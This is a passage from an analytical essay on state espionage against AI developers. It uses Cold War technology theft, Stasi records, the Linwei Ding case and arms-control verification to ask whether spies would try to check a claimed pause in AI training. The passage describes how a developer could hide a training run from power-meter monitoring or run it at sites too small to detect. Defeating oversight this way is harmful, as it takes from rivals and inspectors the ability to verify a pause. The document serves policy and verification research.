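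For AI, it matters which channel a developer closes. An API gives no one physical access to the developer's offices, so closing it does little to hinder a spy. Research visits and foreign offices are closer to what the Soviets exploited. A developer that withholds a model but still invites outside researchers into its laboratories might keep open the channel most useful to spies while closing the one that gave them less reason to spy.

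### Expulsions and planted goods

Vetrov's spying ended after he stabbed two people. Weiss dates the stabbings to around January 1982 and says Vetrov killed a KGB colleague. The Air & Space Forces Association dates them to November and says the dead man was a passer-by. The Soviet authorities first treated the case as an ordinary murder and discovered only later that Vetrov was a spy. They executed him in 1983.

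By then the United States had told its NATO allies what his papers contained. Weiss says these briefings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and that Line X collapsed in Europe and never recovered. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviets in 1983, many of them working under the Ministry of Foreign Trade.

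The white paper, published two years after the expulsions, still describes Soviet operations as highly effective, although it says collection had become harder and more expensive than ever. It projects that collectors would meet over 5,000 requirements between 1981 and 1985, and that the Soviets would make more use of smugglers, allied services and operations outside the United States. The Pentagon had a reason to describe the threat as still serious, just as Weiss had a reason to describe his side's response as decisive. Expelling Line X officers probably badly damaged Line X but did less harm to the rest of the collection system.

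In January 1982 Weiss also suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American agencies let Line X collect altered versions of the items on the list of requirements Vetrov had supplied. These would look genuine but fail later. Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X brought them.

According to Weiss, the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the plan with the help of American companies. Altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment. Faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. The Pentagon added misleading information on stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss considered the operation a great success that the Soviets never detected, but it was his own idea, and he gives no figures for the damage.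 A well-known but disputed story holds that sabotaged control software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline, but Weiss does not mention one.

If Weiss is right, some of the thefts counted in the American statistics may have hurt the Soviet Union. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says in its white paper that documents on the space shuttle saved Soviet industry years of research. Weiss, however, lists the Soviet shuttle among the deception's results and calls it a design NASA had rejected. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The Office may not have known about the deception, or may have wanted to protect it.

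A thief who steals the weights of a public AI model can check the stolen copy by comparing its answers with those of the product on sale. If the developer has withheld the model, the thief has no such product to use. The thief could still test whether the copy was good at hacking, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer had planted a version with hidden faults.

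## What do East German records and recent chip cases show?

The American figures on Soviet collection cover only a few years, and they came from a department that wanted tighter export controls. East Germany left a fuller record. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, logged the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West supplied over two decades, and the database happened to survive the regime's collapse. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to estimate how much espionage helped East German industry keep up with West Germany's.

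### The Stasi's database

Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe the database in detail in a working paper with the same title. Between 1968 and 1989, 2,968 informants supplied 189,725 items. For each item, Stasi staff entered the date, the informant's code name and a few keywords, such as "Microelectronics" or "Nuclear Power Plant". They then sent the material to state companies and research institutes that might use it. The median informant supplied four items, while the most productive, code-named Froebel, sent 5,344 from the East German embassy in Washington.

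The two economists matched as many as they could of the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries. This let them link 151,627 items to at least one industry. Computers and electronics account for 100,279 of these, or about two thirds, and chemicals come second with 33,409. (An item can count towards several industries.)

Electronics ranked so high largely because the East German leadership decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computers. The Stasi went after companies such as IBM and Siemens. It also took requests from East German companies, much as the KGB did from Soviet ministries. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company, requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a memory chip in June and more of the technology in September.

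### From stolen papers to productivity

Glitz and Meyersson measure the benefit by total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that its workers and equipment do not account for. If *Y* is output, *K* capital and *L* labour, productivity is the *A* in this equation:

*Y* = *A* *K*^α *L*^(1−α)

They set α at 0.33, a standard value, and worked out *A* for each industry in West and East Germany. Then they checked whether the gap narrowed more in industries on which the Stasi had recently received more material. In simplified form, they estimated:

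change in ln(*A*_W/*A*_E) = ρ*S* + η*P* − θ ln(*A*_W/*A*_E) + industry effect + year effect

*S* is the number of items that arrived over three years, per million euros of the industry's East German output. The change in the gap covers the following three years, so engineers have time to use what they received. *P* is the difference between the two countries in patent applications, a rough measure of their own research. The θ term accounts for the chance that an industry far behind may catch up faster anyway. The last two terms remove lasting differences between industries and anything that affected all of them in the same year.

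In the 2017 version, ρ is −0.049. One standard deviation in the flow of items was about 1.4 per million euros, so an industry with that much more stolen material closed the gap by roughly an extra 7% over three years.

The published article concludes that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. By the 2017 figures, West German productivity in 1989 was about 2.9 times East Germany's, so East Germany was at about 35% of the West German level and would have been at about 30% without espionage. Other versions of the estimate differ. The 2017 paper's simulation implies a loss of about 6%, and BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports a gap 9.5% bigger in another version. All of these estimates indicate that espionage helped East Germany, but the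 size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

### Which way the causation runs

Other factors could have affected both an industry's stock of stolen papers and its productivity. If West German companies in an industry were inventing a lot, informants would have had more to steal while the productivity gap between West and East Germany widened, which would make espionage look less useful than it was. The Stasi might also have sent informants into industries that East Germany expected to do well in anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was.

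Glitz and Meyersson try two ways around this. One relies on informants who were already reporting in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before it could know how each industry would fare over the next two decades. From what these informants reported on in 1970, Glitz and Meyersson predict how much material each industry would receive later, and they use only the part of the flow that this prediction explains. The effect is slightly larger, at −0.066.

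The other test uses informants who stopped reporting. When a productive informant retired or lost his job, the Stasi received less material for reasons that probably had nothing to do with its plans. This test gives an estimate of −0.121, more than twice the original. It would overstate the effect if West German counterintelligence focused on the industries that were advancing fastest, but the authors know of no sign that it did. Neither test's result differs from the original estimate by more than chance could explain.

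The same calculation for 18 other developed countries, which East German spying was not expected to help, showed no systematic effect. The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed because East German productivity rose. West German productivity did not measurably fall, presumably because the two economies hardly competed for customers.

These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the espionage helped, but the data come from only 16 industries in one planned economy, whose output had to be converted into Western prices.

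### Valuable items and able users

In 1980 the Stasi began to grade the information it received, and its evaluators rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". After Glitz and Meyersson filled in missing grades from each informant's average, they found that one of these items had more than 70 times the effect of a typical one. Benefits did not rise consistently with grade, since items one grade lower had no measurable benefit and some of the poorly graded ones did. But the published article also attributes most of the gains to a few high-quality items.

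The number of documents a spy service steals is therefore a poor measure of what it gains. A service could steal twice as many and gain almost nothing, or steal one file that matters more than all the rest. The weights of a leading AI model would presumably be very valuable.

The returns also depended on how far behind an industry was. The 2017 paper splits its observations into quarters by the size of the productivity gap, and separately by how much less East Germany imported, relative to output, than West Germany did. In the table, a more negative number means the same amount of stolen material closed more of the gap.

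| Quarter of observations | Effect, by productivity gap | Effect, by import gap |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | −0.388 | −0.060 |
| Second | −0.128 | −0.073 |
| Third | −0.065 | −0.057 |
| Largest gap | −0.032 | −0.023 |

Stolen material helped East Germany about twelve times as much where it was nearly level with the West as where it was far behind. The study's explanation is that engineers near the frontier could use the material. The same probably applies to stolen AI training methods, but less so to stolen weights.

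The Stasi did not direct its effort to where the returns were highest. About two thirds of the classified items went to computers and electronics, an industry in which East Germany still fell further behind. West German productivity in that industry was 376% above East Germany's in 1972, a much wider gap than average, and 416% above in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the gap would have reached 562% without espionage, so the effort helped. But a state that chose its targets by expected return would probably have sent more of its informants elsewhere. Political leaders may likewise order their services to pursue a famous AI model with little thought for whether their own engineers could make good use of it.

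Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patents afterwards. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, considers the Stasi's technical espionage a failure, partly for this reason and partly because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage damaged research but find that the gains outweighed the damage.

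### Did the embargo cause the spying?

Western governments restricted exports to the communist countries through CoCom, a body that kept a shared list of controlled goods. The list at first covered mainly weapons technology, and later included many industrial products with possible military uses. Glitz and Meyersson write that East German industrial espionage was largely a response to these restrictions, and that East Germany relied on it more as the embargo tightened in the 1980s. One of the Stasi's technical departments dealt with machine building and "embargo goods". Glitz and Meyersson give these points as historical background and do not test them in their calculations.

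The annual totals in the database fit the claim at first sight. The number of items fell from 12,145 in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, as East-West trade became easier. After Western governments tightened their controls again, it rose to 10,487 in 1985 and 15,658 in 1988, 132% more than in 1979.

However, the timing does not match very closely. In 1982, two years after President Carter cancelled computer sales to the Soviet Union, the total was still only 7,727. The steepest rise came after 1986, when the embargo had been strict for years and East Germany was trying to make its one-megabit chip. The Stasi also recruited more informants from the mid-1980s. A political campaign to build computers could have produced the same increase under a steady embargo. The totals also count what informants delivered, which may change even when effort does not.

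A better test would compare industries. If closing access caused the spying, the Stasi should have increased its collection most where the embargo tightened most. Glitz and Meyersson report no such comparison. The last column of the table instead compares the value of stolen material by how scarce imports were. The four effects are too close together to tell apart, so stolen material appears not to have been worth more where imports were scarcer. Glitz and Meyersson (2016) had suggested in a preliminary draft that espionage was particularly effective without free trade, but the 2017 test does not support this.

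The paper suggests that imports may have had two opposite effects. Engineers can learn some of what a spy would have told them from an imported machine, which makes spying less useful. But they can also use the machine to apply stolen know-how, which makes spying more useful. The argument about withheld models is based only on the first effect. In AI, the second might appear if a company used stolen training methods on chips it had bought legally.

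The study therefore measures what East Germany gained from spying. Its 13.3% figure doesn't show how much more East Germany spied because the West closed off access.

The Stasi seems to have spied far less than would have been worthwhile, most likely because it could not find enough people with access. A former head of its foreign intelligence branch put the annual operating budget in the late 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Glitz and Meyersson estimate the benefit of the spying in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks. Even if the budget omits salaries and the estimate is several times too high, another good informant would have been worth much more than they cost. If intelligence services today face the same limit, they could value a withheld model much more than a public one and still be unable to spy on its developer much harder.

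BSE Focus says the results might not apply today because East Germany was under an embargo and had a planned economy, and because spying technology has since changed. One hacker with the right access can now copy more in a night than most Stasi informants supplied in their careers.

### Chip secrets after the controls of 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This is the closest recent example of a country closing off a technology in which it and its allies have a clear lead. If closing off a technology causes theft, chip technology should have been stolen more often afterwards than it would have been without the restrictions.

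Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2025) has the most useful list of cases. They searched court filings, government announcements, news articles and security companies' reports for foreign attempts to steal commercial secrets from American firms. They found 164 attempts between 1995 and 2024, of which 126 succeeded, and they attribute 129 of the 164 to China. Semiconductors were the most frequent target, and 88% of the targeted industries make products with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of industries in general.

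In more than half the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed firms in its narrowly defined industry. This supports the idea that thieves concentrate on whoever is ahead, although Kao and Tadepalli rank the firms by revenue, not by how advanced their technology is. The thieves may also be less selective than the cases suggest, because a large company has more employees who might steal, more money to spend on catching them, and a better chance of interesting a prosecutor.

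Kao and Tadepalli estimate that five years after a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending are about 40% lower than they would have been. Failed attempts have no such effect, which suggests that the theft itself causes the losses. China's exports in the affected industries fall at first and then recover, with no net increase over ten years. In the East German case, the thief gained and the victim had no visible loss, but American and Chinese companies compete for customers in a way that East and West German companies did not.

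Revenue losses are greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that in faster-moving industries, stolen technology soon goes out of date anyway. By that reasoning, an AI developer would lose less business from a theft than a paint manufacturer would. But lost business is a poor measure of the harm if the stolen model can break into a power company's computers.

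### More theft or more prosecution?

A list of known cases reflects both how much people steal and how hard the authorities look. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that they see only detected and reported cases, which may differ greatly from the rest. They do not test the effect of export controls.

Their list would make a poor basis for such a test because it averages five or six cases a year across all industries, so a single industry has very few. For example, if chip companies normally suffered one known theft a year, one would expect two cases in two years, but chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven. A doubling after October 2022 would therefore be weak evidence of a real increase.

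American enforcement also changed several times. Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, when one of its main worries was France. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants under the act between 1997 and 2008, and 52% between 2009 and 2015. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, which had produced more than 70 cases by 2021. Critics said it singled out scientists of Chinese origin, and the department ended it in February 2022, eight months before the chip controls. The number of prosecutions could easily have fallen while thefts increased, or risen because officials had begun to treat chips as a matter of national security.

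Cases also usually become public after a delay, so a list that ends in 2024 will miss many of the thefts that began after the controls. To separate the effects, a researcher would need the date each theft began, several more years of cases, and a comparison with technologies that the United States did not restrict. The available cases do not yet support a claim that the 2022 controls caused more theft.

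### Linwei Ding and Google's chips

The best-known AI case of these years shows how misleading the date of charges can be. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying confidential files to his personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, well after the chip controls, but he had started copying files more than four months before them.

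The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the files the engineer took, which described Google's own AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training and running large models. He did not take a model. Google had kept these chip and system designs from everyone, including its American competitors. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

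In the summer of 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he had an intern use his Google identity card so he would seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company.

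The American Economic Espionage Act has one offence for stealing trade secrets and a more serious one for doing so to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of each, which the Justice Department called the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while taking the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

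Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a talent programme backed by the Chinese government, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, months after the copying that the judge considered. The order of events suggests that he stole for his own purposes and later looked for public money. In such a case, the state may still end up with the technology even if no intelligence officer asked for it, and its subsidies may encourage other people to steal.

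Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing twelve days later he called it systematic and brazen. He gave Ding a day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Ding copied Google's files for almost a year despite his feeble methods, which suggests that the company was poorly defended against a more capable thief.

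Cases outside the United States are just as mixed. South Korean prosecutors accuse former Samsung employees of taking memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, starting in 2016, six years before the American controls. In 2025 a Dutch court convicted a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML, the leading maker of chip-printing machines, of passing technical files to Russia. The same year, Taiwanese prosecutors charged former employees of the chipmaker TSMC with stealing secrets of its most advanced manufacturing process, known as 2-nanometre. The prosecutors say the secrets were meant to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, win more of TSMC's business. Japan is a partner in the controls, and no government had cut Tokyo Electron off from technology.

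## Would a rival spy to check whether a pause is real?

A state may want to spy on an AI developer even if it has no use for the weights. When a developer announces that it has paused training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their work in 2026, outsiders have to take its word for it. A rival government would like to know whether the training has really stopped. It would also like to know whether staff still use the withheld model, because a developer could stop training but use the model to speed up its research.

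A rival that slows its own programme in response to a false pause will fall behind. If the pause is real, the rival can slow down safely or use the time to catch up. The rival therefore has a motive to spy on the developer to find out whether the pause is real. This motive comes from the developer's claim of restraint, so it would exist even if the rival had an equally good model of its own.

### What a rival can see from outside

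Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, which reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That can power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A site of this size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 100 chips, however, fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study that used open sources, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

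Chip purchases also leave records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They do not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it worked hard to do so.

A developer's main data centres are usually easy to find, but a satellite can't show what the chips inside are doing. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers. If a developer stops training, it can switch the spare chips to customer use, and the site may draw about as much electricity as before.

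A more detailed measurement of power could distinguish training from running a finished model. The chips in a large training run all calculate at once and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Running a finished model doesn't produce this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method of detecting it. When the operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. An operator who varied the work in each step as much as possible could hide up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, hiding this way took 93 to 267% more computation for the same result.

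Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings. Their method needs a meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second and that the operator can't tamper with. A foreign intelligence service would rarely have one. Even with a meter, it would learn only that the developer was probably training something, not which model or whether staff were using the withheld one.

Research is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. A developer could therefore pause its large training runs while continuing to improve its methods.

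| What the rival wants to know | What it can see from outside | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the developer building more data centres? | Construction, permits, chip purchases | Usually nothing |
| Are its data centres running? | Cooling equipment, electricity use if the utility shares its records | Usually nothing |
| Is it training a large model? | Very little | A power meter at the site, a human source or network access |
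| Do its staff use the withheld model? | Almost nothing | A human source or network access |
| Is it still developing new methods? | Publications and job advertisements | A human source or access to staff messages |

### How checking can turn into stealing

Many employees could report that a pause was not real. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 people credited by OpenAI with work on GPT-4 and 1,254 credited by Google with work on Gemini. A product manager who has never had access to the weights would be almost no help in stealing a model, but could still pass on the news that a training run had restarted.

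But a product manager might not hear about a secret training run. An intelligence service would get a more reliable answer from the records of the computers that do the training, or from the copies of the model that engineers save along the way, which change only if training continues. An engineer or hacker who can read those copies can also read the model's weights. To find out whether staff use the withheld model, the service could recruit someone with an account on it. That person could also save the model's answers, which would allow, on a small scale, the distillation that withholding the model had prevented.

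Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a single unpatched flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Staff messages could show whether a pause was real, and might also describe the developer's training methods. On their proposed ladder of hostile acts, reading a developer's communications is the lowest rung, and stealing weights and secretly sabotaging a training run share the next. A developer that discovers an intruder reading its messages cannot know whether the intruder would have gone on to theft or sabotage.

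The intruder's own service may not know either whether it will only check the pause or also steal the weights. Much of the effort in an operation goes into getting access. If a service has already gained access to check a pause, stealing the weights takes less additional effort than in the earlier calculation, which counted the whole effort as part of the theft. But copying terabytes of data might expose a source who could otherwise have reported for years, so a government that cares more about warning than about the model has a reason not to copy the weights.

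### How much a single report can prove

Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a pause is real. It has a source at the developer who will report "no training" with probability 0.9 if the pause is real. If the pause is false, the source will still report "no training" with probability 0.4, because the developer may hide the work from most of its staff. After one such report, the probability that the pause is real is:

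(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

This probability is higher than 0.5, but it still leaves almost a one in three chance that the developer is training in secret. Few governments would stop collecting intelligence at that point. The next table shows how further reports would change the probability if each came from an independent source of the same quality.

| Reports received | Probability that the pause is real |
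|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| One "no training" | 0.69 |
| Two "no training" | 0.84 |
| Three "no training" | 0.92 |
| Four "no training" | 0.96 |
| Three "no training", one "training" | 0.65 |

To be 95% sure that the pause is real, the rival needs four reassuring reports. But if it is real, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of four sources will wrongly report training (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). One such mistake leaves the rival less confident than it was after the first report. Sources inside one company are also rarely independent. Four employees who repeat what they heard at the same staff meeting count as only one report.

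One excellent source would be more useful. If a source would miss secret training only 5% of the time, a single "no training" report would raise the probability that the pause is real to 0.95. Such a source would probably need access to the training computers, so a rival that wants certainty has a reason to recruit people who could also steal the weights.

What the rival learns also goes out of date. If there is a 10% chance each month that a developer will secretly end a real pause, the 0.69 probability that the pause is real falls back to about 0.5 in three months. A rival that wants to stay informed has to keep its sources in place for as long as the pause lasts.

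### Germany's bomb and Soviet missiles

The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. It later sent a team, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies across Europe and find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the mission's scientists studied captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The United States still continued work on its own bomb, and the mission followed the troops into Germany. There it removed uranium, equipment and documents, and detained leading physicists, partly to keep them out of Soviet hands.

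Alsos therefore answered its question, but this did not slow the American programme. The team went to check on a rival's work and ended up taking what remained of it. It also had an advantage that no peacetime spy has, because an army had already captured the laboratories.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a less intrusive way to check on each other's missiles, a form of spying that both accepted because it made an agreement possible. Their 1972 arms treaties relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception. Scher notes that from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) onwards, such treaties explicitly allowed each side to use these methods and forbade the other to interfere with them.

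The timing supports this explanation. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that SALT I succeeded because satellites had since become good enough. The treaty covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. Giving a rival access to an AI developer's training computers would be riskier than letting it photograph a silo, because the rival could copy the model.

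### The American renunciation of 1969

The closest precedent for a voluntary pause is President Nixon's decision, announced in November 1969, to give up US biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The two countries then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the version they agreed on dropped the on-site verification that a British draft had included.

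The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme became the largest and most sophisticated any nation has ever had and continued at least into the 1990s, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

American deception may have been one of the reasons. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, an opinion article from the Virtual Biosecurity Center. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff identified the agent as Dmitri Polyakov,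 a GRU general. Other American agencies knew nothing about the messages, according to the article.

How much the deception mattered is disputed. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggest only that it "may have" encouraged the Soviet programme. They are more confident that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. But the programme had existed since the 1920s, and CISSM gives a small group that included scientists much of the credit for keeping it going. Officials who wanted the programme to grow would have found the false reports convenient, and might have expanded it without them.

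An apparently well-placed source told the Soviets that a real renunciation was false. In the worked example, one report of "training" lowers the probability that the pause is real from 0.5 to 0.14. If the other side's counterintelligence wrote that report, the rival would be better off without the source.

Companies sometimes plant false files in their networks to catch intruders. If a developer that has paused training plants fake records of a training run, an intruder may take them as proof that the pause is fake. A government agency could also plant such records to mislead a foreign intelligence service, without telling the developer.

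### When inspection reveals too much

Inspectors could settle many of these doubts, but states have usually refused to let them in. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. An agreement between them requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by using the information against its rival than by keeping the agreement.

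They express the first condition as an inequality. In simplified notation, spying alone can support an agreement if:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*τ* is the chance that spies notice cheating in a given period, and *λ* is the chance that it succeeds in that period. *G* is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than if the agreement collapses, *k* is what the cheater gives up by trying, and *S* is the benefit the agreement offers as a reward for compliance. The factor *δ* discounts what happens in the next period. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

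With invented values of 0.9 for *δ*, 1 for *S*, 4 for *G* and 0.1 for *k*, spies have to notice cheating at least 21% of the time if it has a 10% chance of success per period. If that chance doubles to 20%, they have to notice it at least 61% of the time. By this reasoning, an agreement to pause AI training would probably need good monitoring, because a developer that already has the chips and staff could resume quickly.

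If spying falls short, the state that might arm can admit inspectors to raise *τ*. But it will limit their access, because too much would endanger it. No agreement is possible if the other side needs more access than the state can safely give.

Between the two world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of a battleship, which took years and mostly happened in the open. Aircraft were harder to track because a factory could switch from civilian to military models. Inspectors had managed to check such things in Germany after the First World War, but Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop trusting its promise of protection if inspections revealed this.

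Failure to verify that a state has stopped its weapons programmes can lead to war, as it did in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared that the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. He had good reason, because the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also managed his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

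Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq would have avoided the war if inspections had not threatened the regime. That is hard to know, since the United States was trying to remove Saddam anyway. Their theory also leaves out some domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

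The problem is unusually difficult with an AI developer's computers, because an inspector who wants to confirm that nobody is training a model needs access to the machines that hold the weights. The chips also have both civilian and military uses, as aircraft factories did in the 1930s. A government could easily fear that a rival's inspectors were there to steal the model, and Iraq's experience suggests this fear would sometimes be justified.

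Negotiators have solved this kind of problem before by limiting what inspectors could learn. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own factories on the same terms. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed access to a single production site. A sensor there showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, but revealed no technical details about permitted missiles.

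### Proposals for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that might give its owner overwhelming power. They compare the result to nuclear deterrence and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Espionage comes first, because a state must know what a project is doing before deciding whether to attack it. The three have little faith in voluntary pauses, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

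They also argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, rather than relying on espionage alone. But the same threat makes inspections more dangerous to accept, because an inspector who learns where a data centre is vulnerable also learns how to disable it. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem.

Proposals for verified agreements also include spying. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Unlike the other methods, intelligence services may work without the target's cooperation, but their findings are harder for other countries to check.

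The methods that rely on people could be ready first. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be in place within a year. Baker and colleagues say the technical methods need much more development before they could withstand a state determined to cheat. They propose devices that would check how the chips are used while keeping models, data and code confidential, much as the missile sensor protected other designs.

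None of this would end espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, assumes that every party will keep gathering intelligence on the others and that the treaty's technical body will depend on the parties for key information. After comparing 28 methods, Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects.

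### Would such spying reassure or provoke?

Spying reassures a rival only if it can find good evidence that nothing is happening. Satellites provided such evidence about missile silos with little harm to the country being watched. Outside evidence of an AI pause is weak, so a rival would have to spy inside the developer to get better evidence. A developer that catches a spy will probably assume the spy came to steal the model's weights. It may then tighten security, and its government may expel diplomats or press it to resume training, so spying to confirm a pause could help end it.

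A rival that can't see what an AI developer is doing may be just as dangerous as one that can. By 2002 American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that Iraq still had weapons programmes, but they continued to believe it did because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things. A state that expects a rival to cheat could likewise believe that a developer's pause is fake, even without evidence. Some successful spying is probably better for stability than none, if it is limited to satellites, purchase records and what employees say.

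Verification agreed between the two sides could replace some of this spying. Suppose a paused developer let an outside body install a power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated. If their results held in a real data centre, a day's reading with no sign of training would raise the probability that the pause was real from 0.5 to about 0.88, even allowing for the best method of hiding training that they found. (The calculation is 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.13), where 0.13 is the chance of missing a hidden run.) Two of the ordinary human sources in the worked example could not raise it that far, and the meter would not require anyone to have access to the weights.

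The meter would cover only the sites the developer had declared. A rival would still look for hidden ones, so some spying would move from the developer's offices to chip dealers, construction firms and electricity companies. The rival would also have to find out whether staff were using the withheld model, since the meter can't show that.

Verification would not discourage a state that wants the weights. Such a state might welcome an inspection agreement, because it could put its own people on the team, as the CIA did in Iraq. Meters and sensors that report only a yes or a no are therefore safer for the developer than visiting experts, although a rival would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them.

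## Does holding a model back make it harder to steal?

A developer that withholds a model doesn't have to serve it to customers, so it can keep the weights on fewer machines, disconnect those machines from the internet and give fewer people access. But a developer can withhold a model without taking any of these steps. If thousands of staff and software agents use the model all day, it may be nearly as exposed to theft as a model on general sale.

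### Who and what can reach the model

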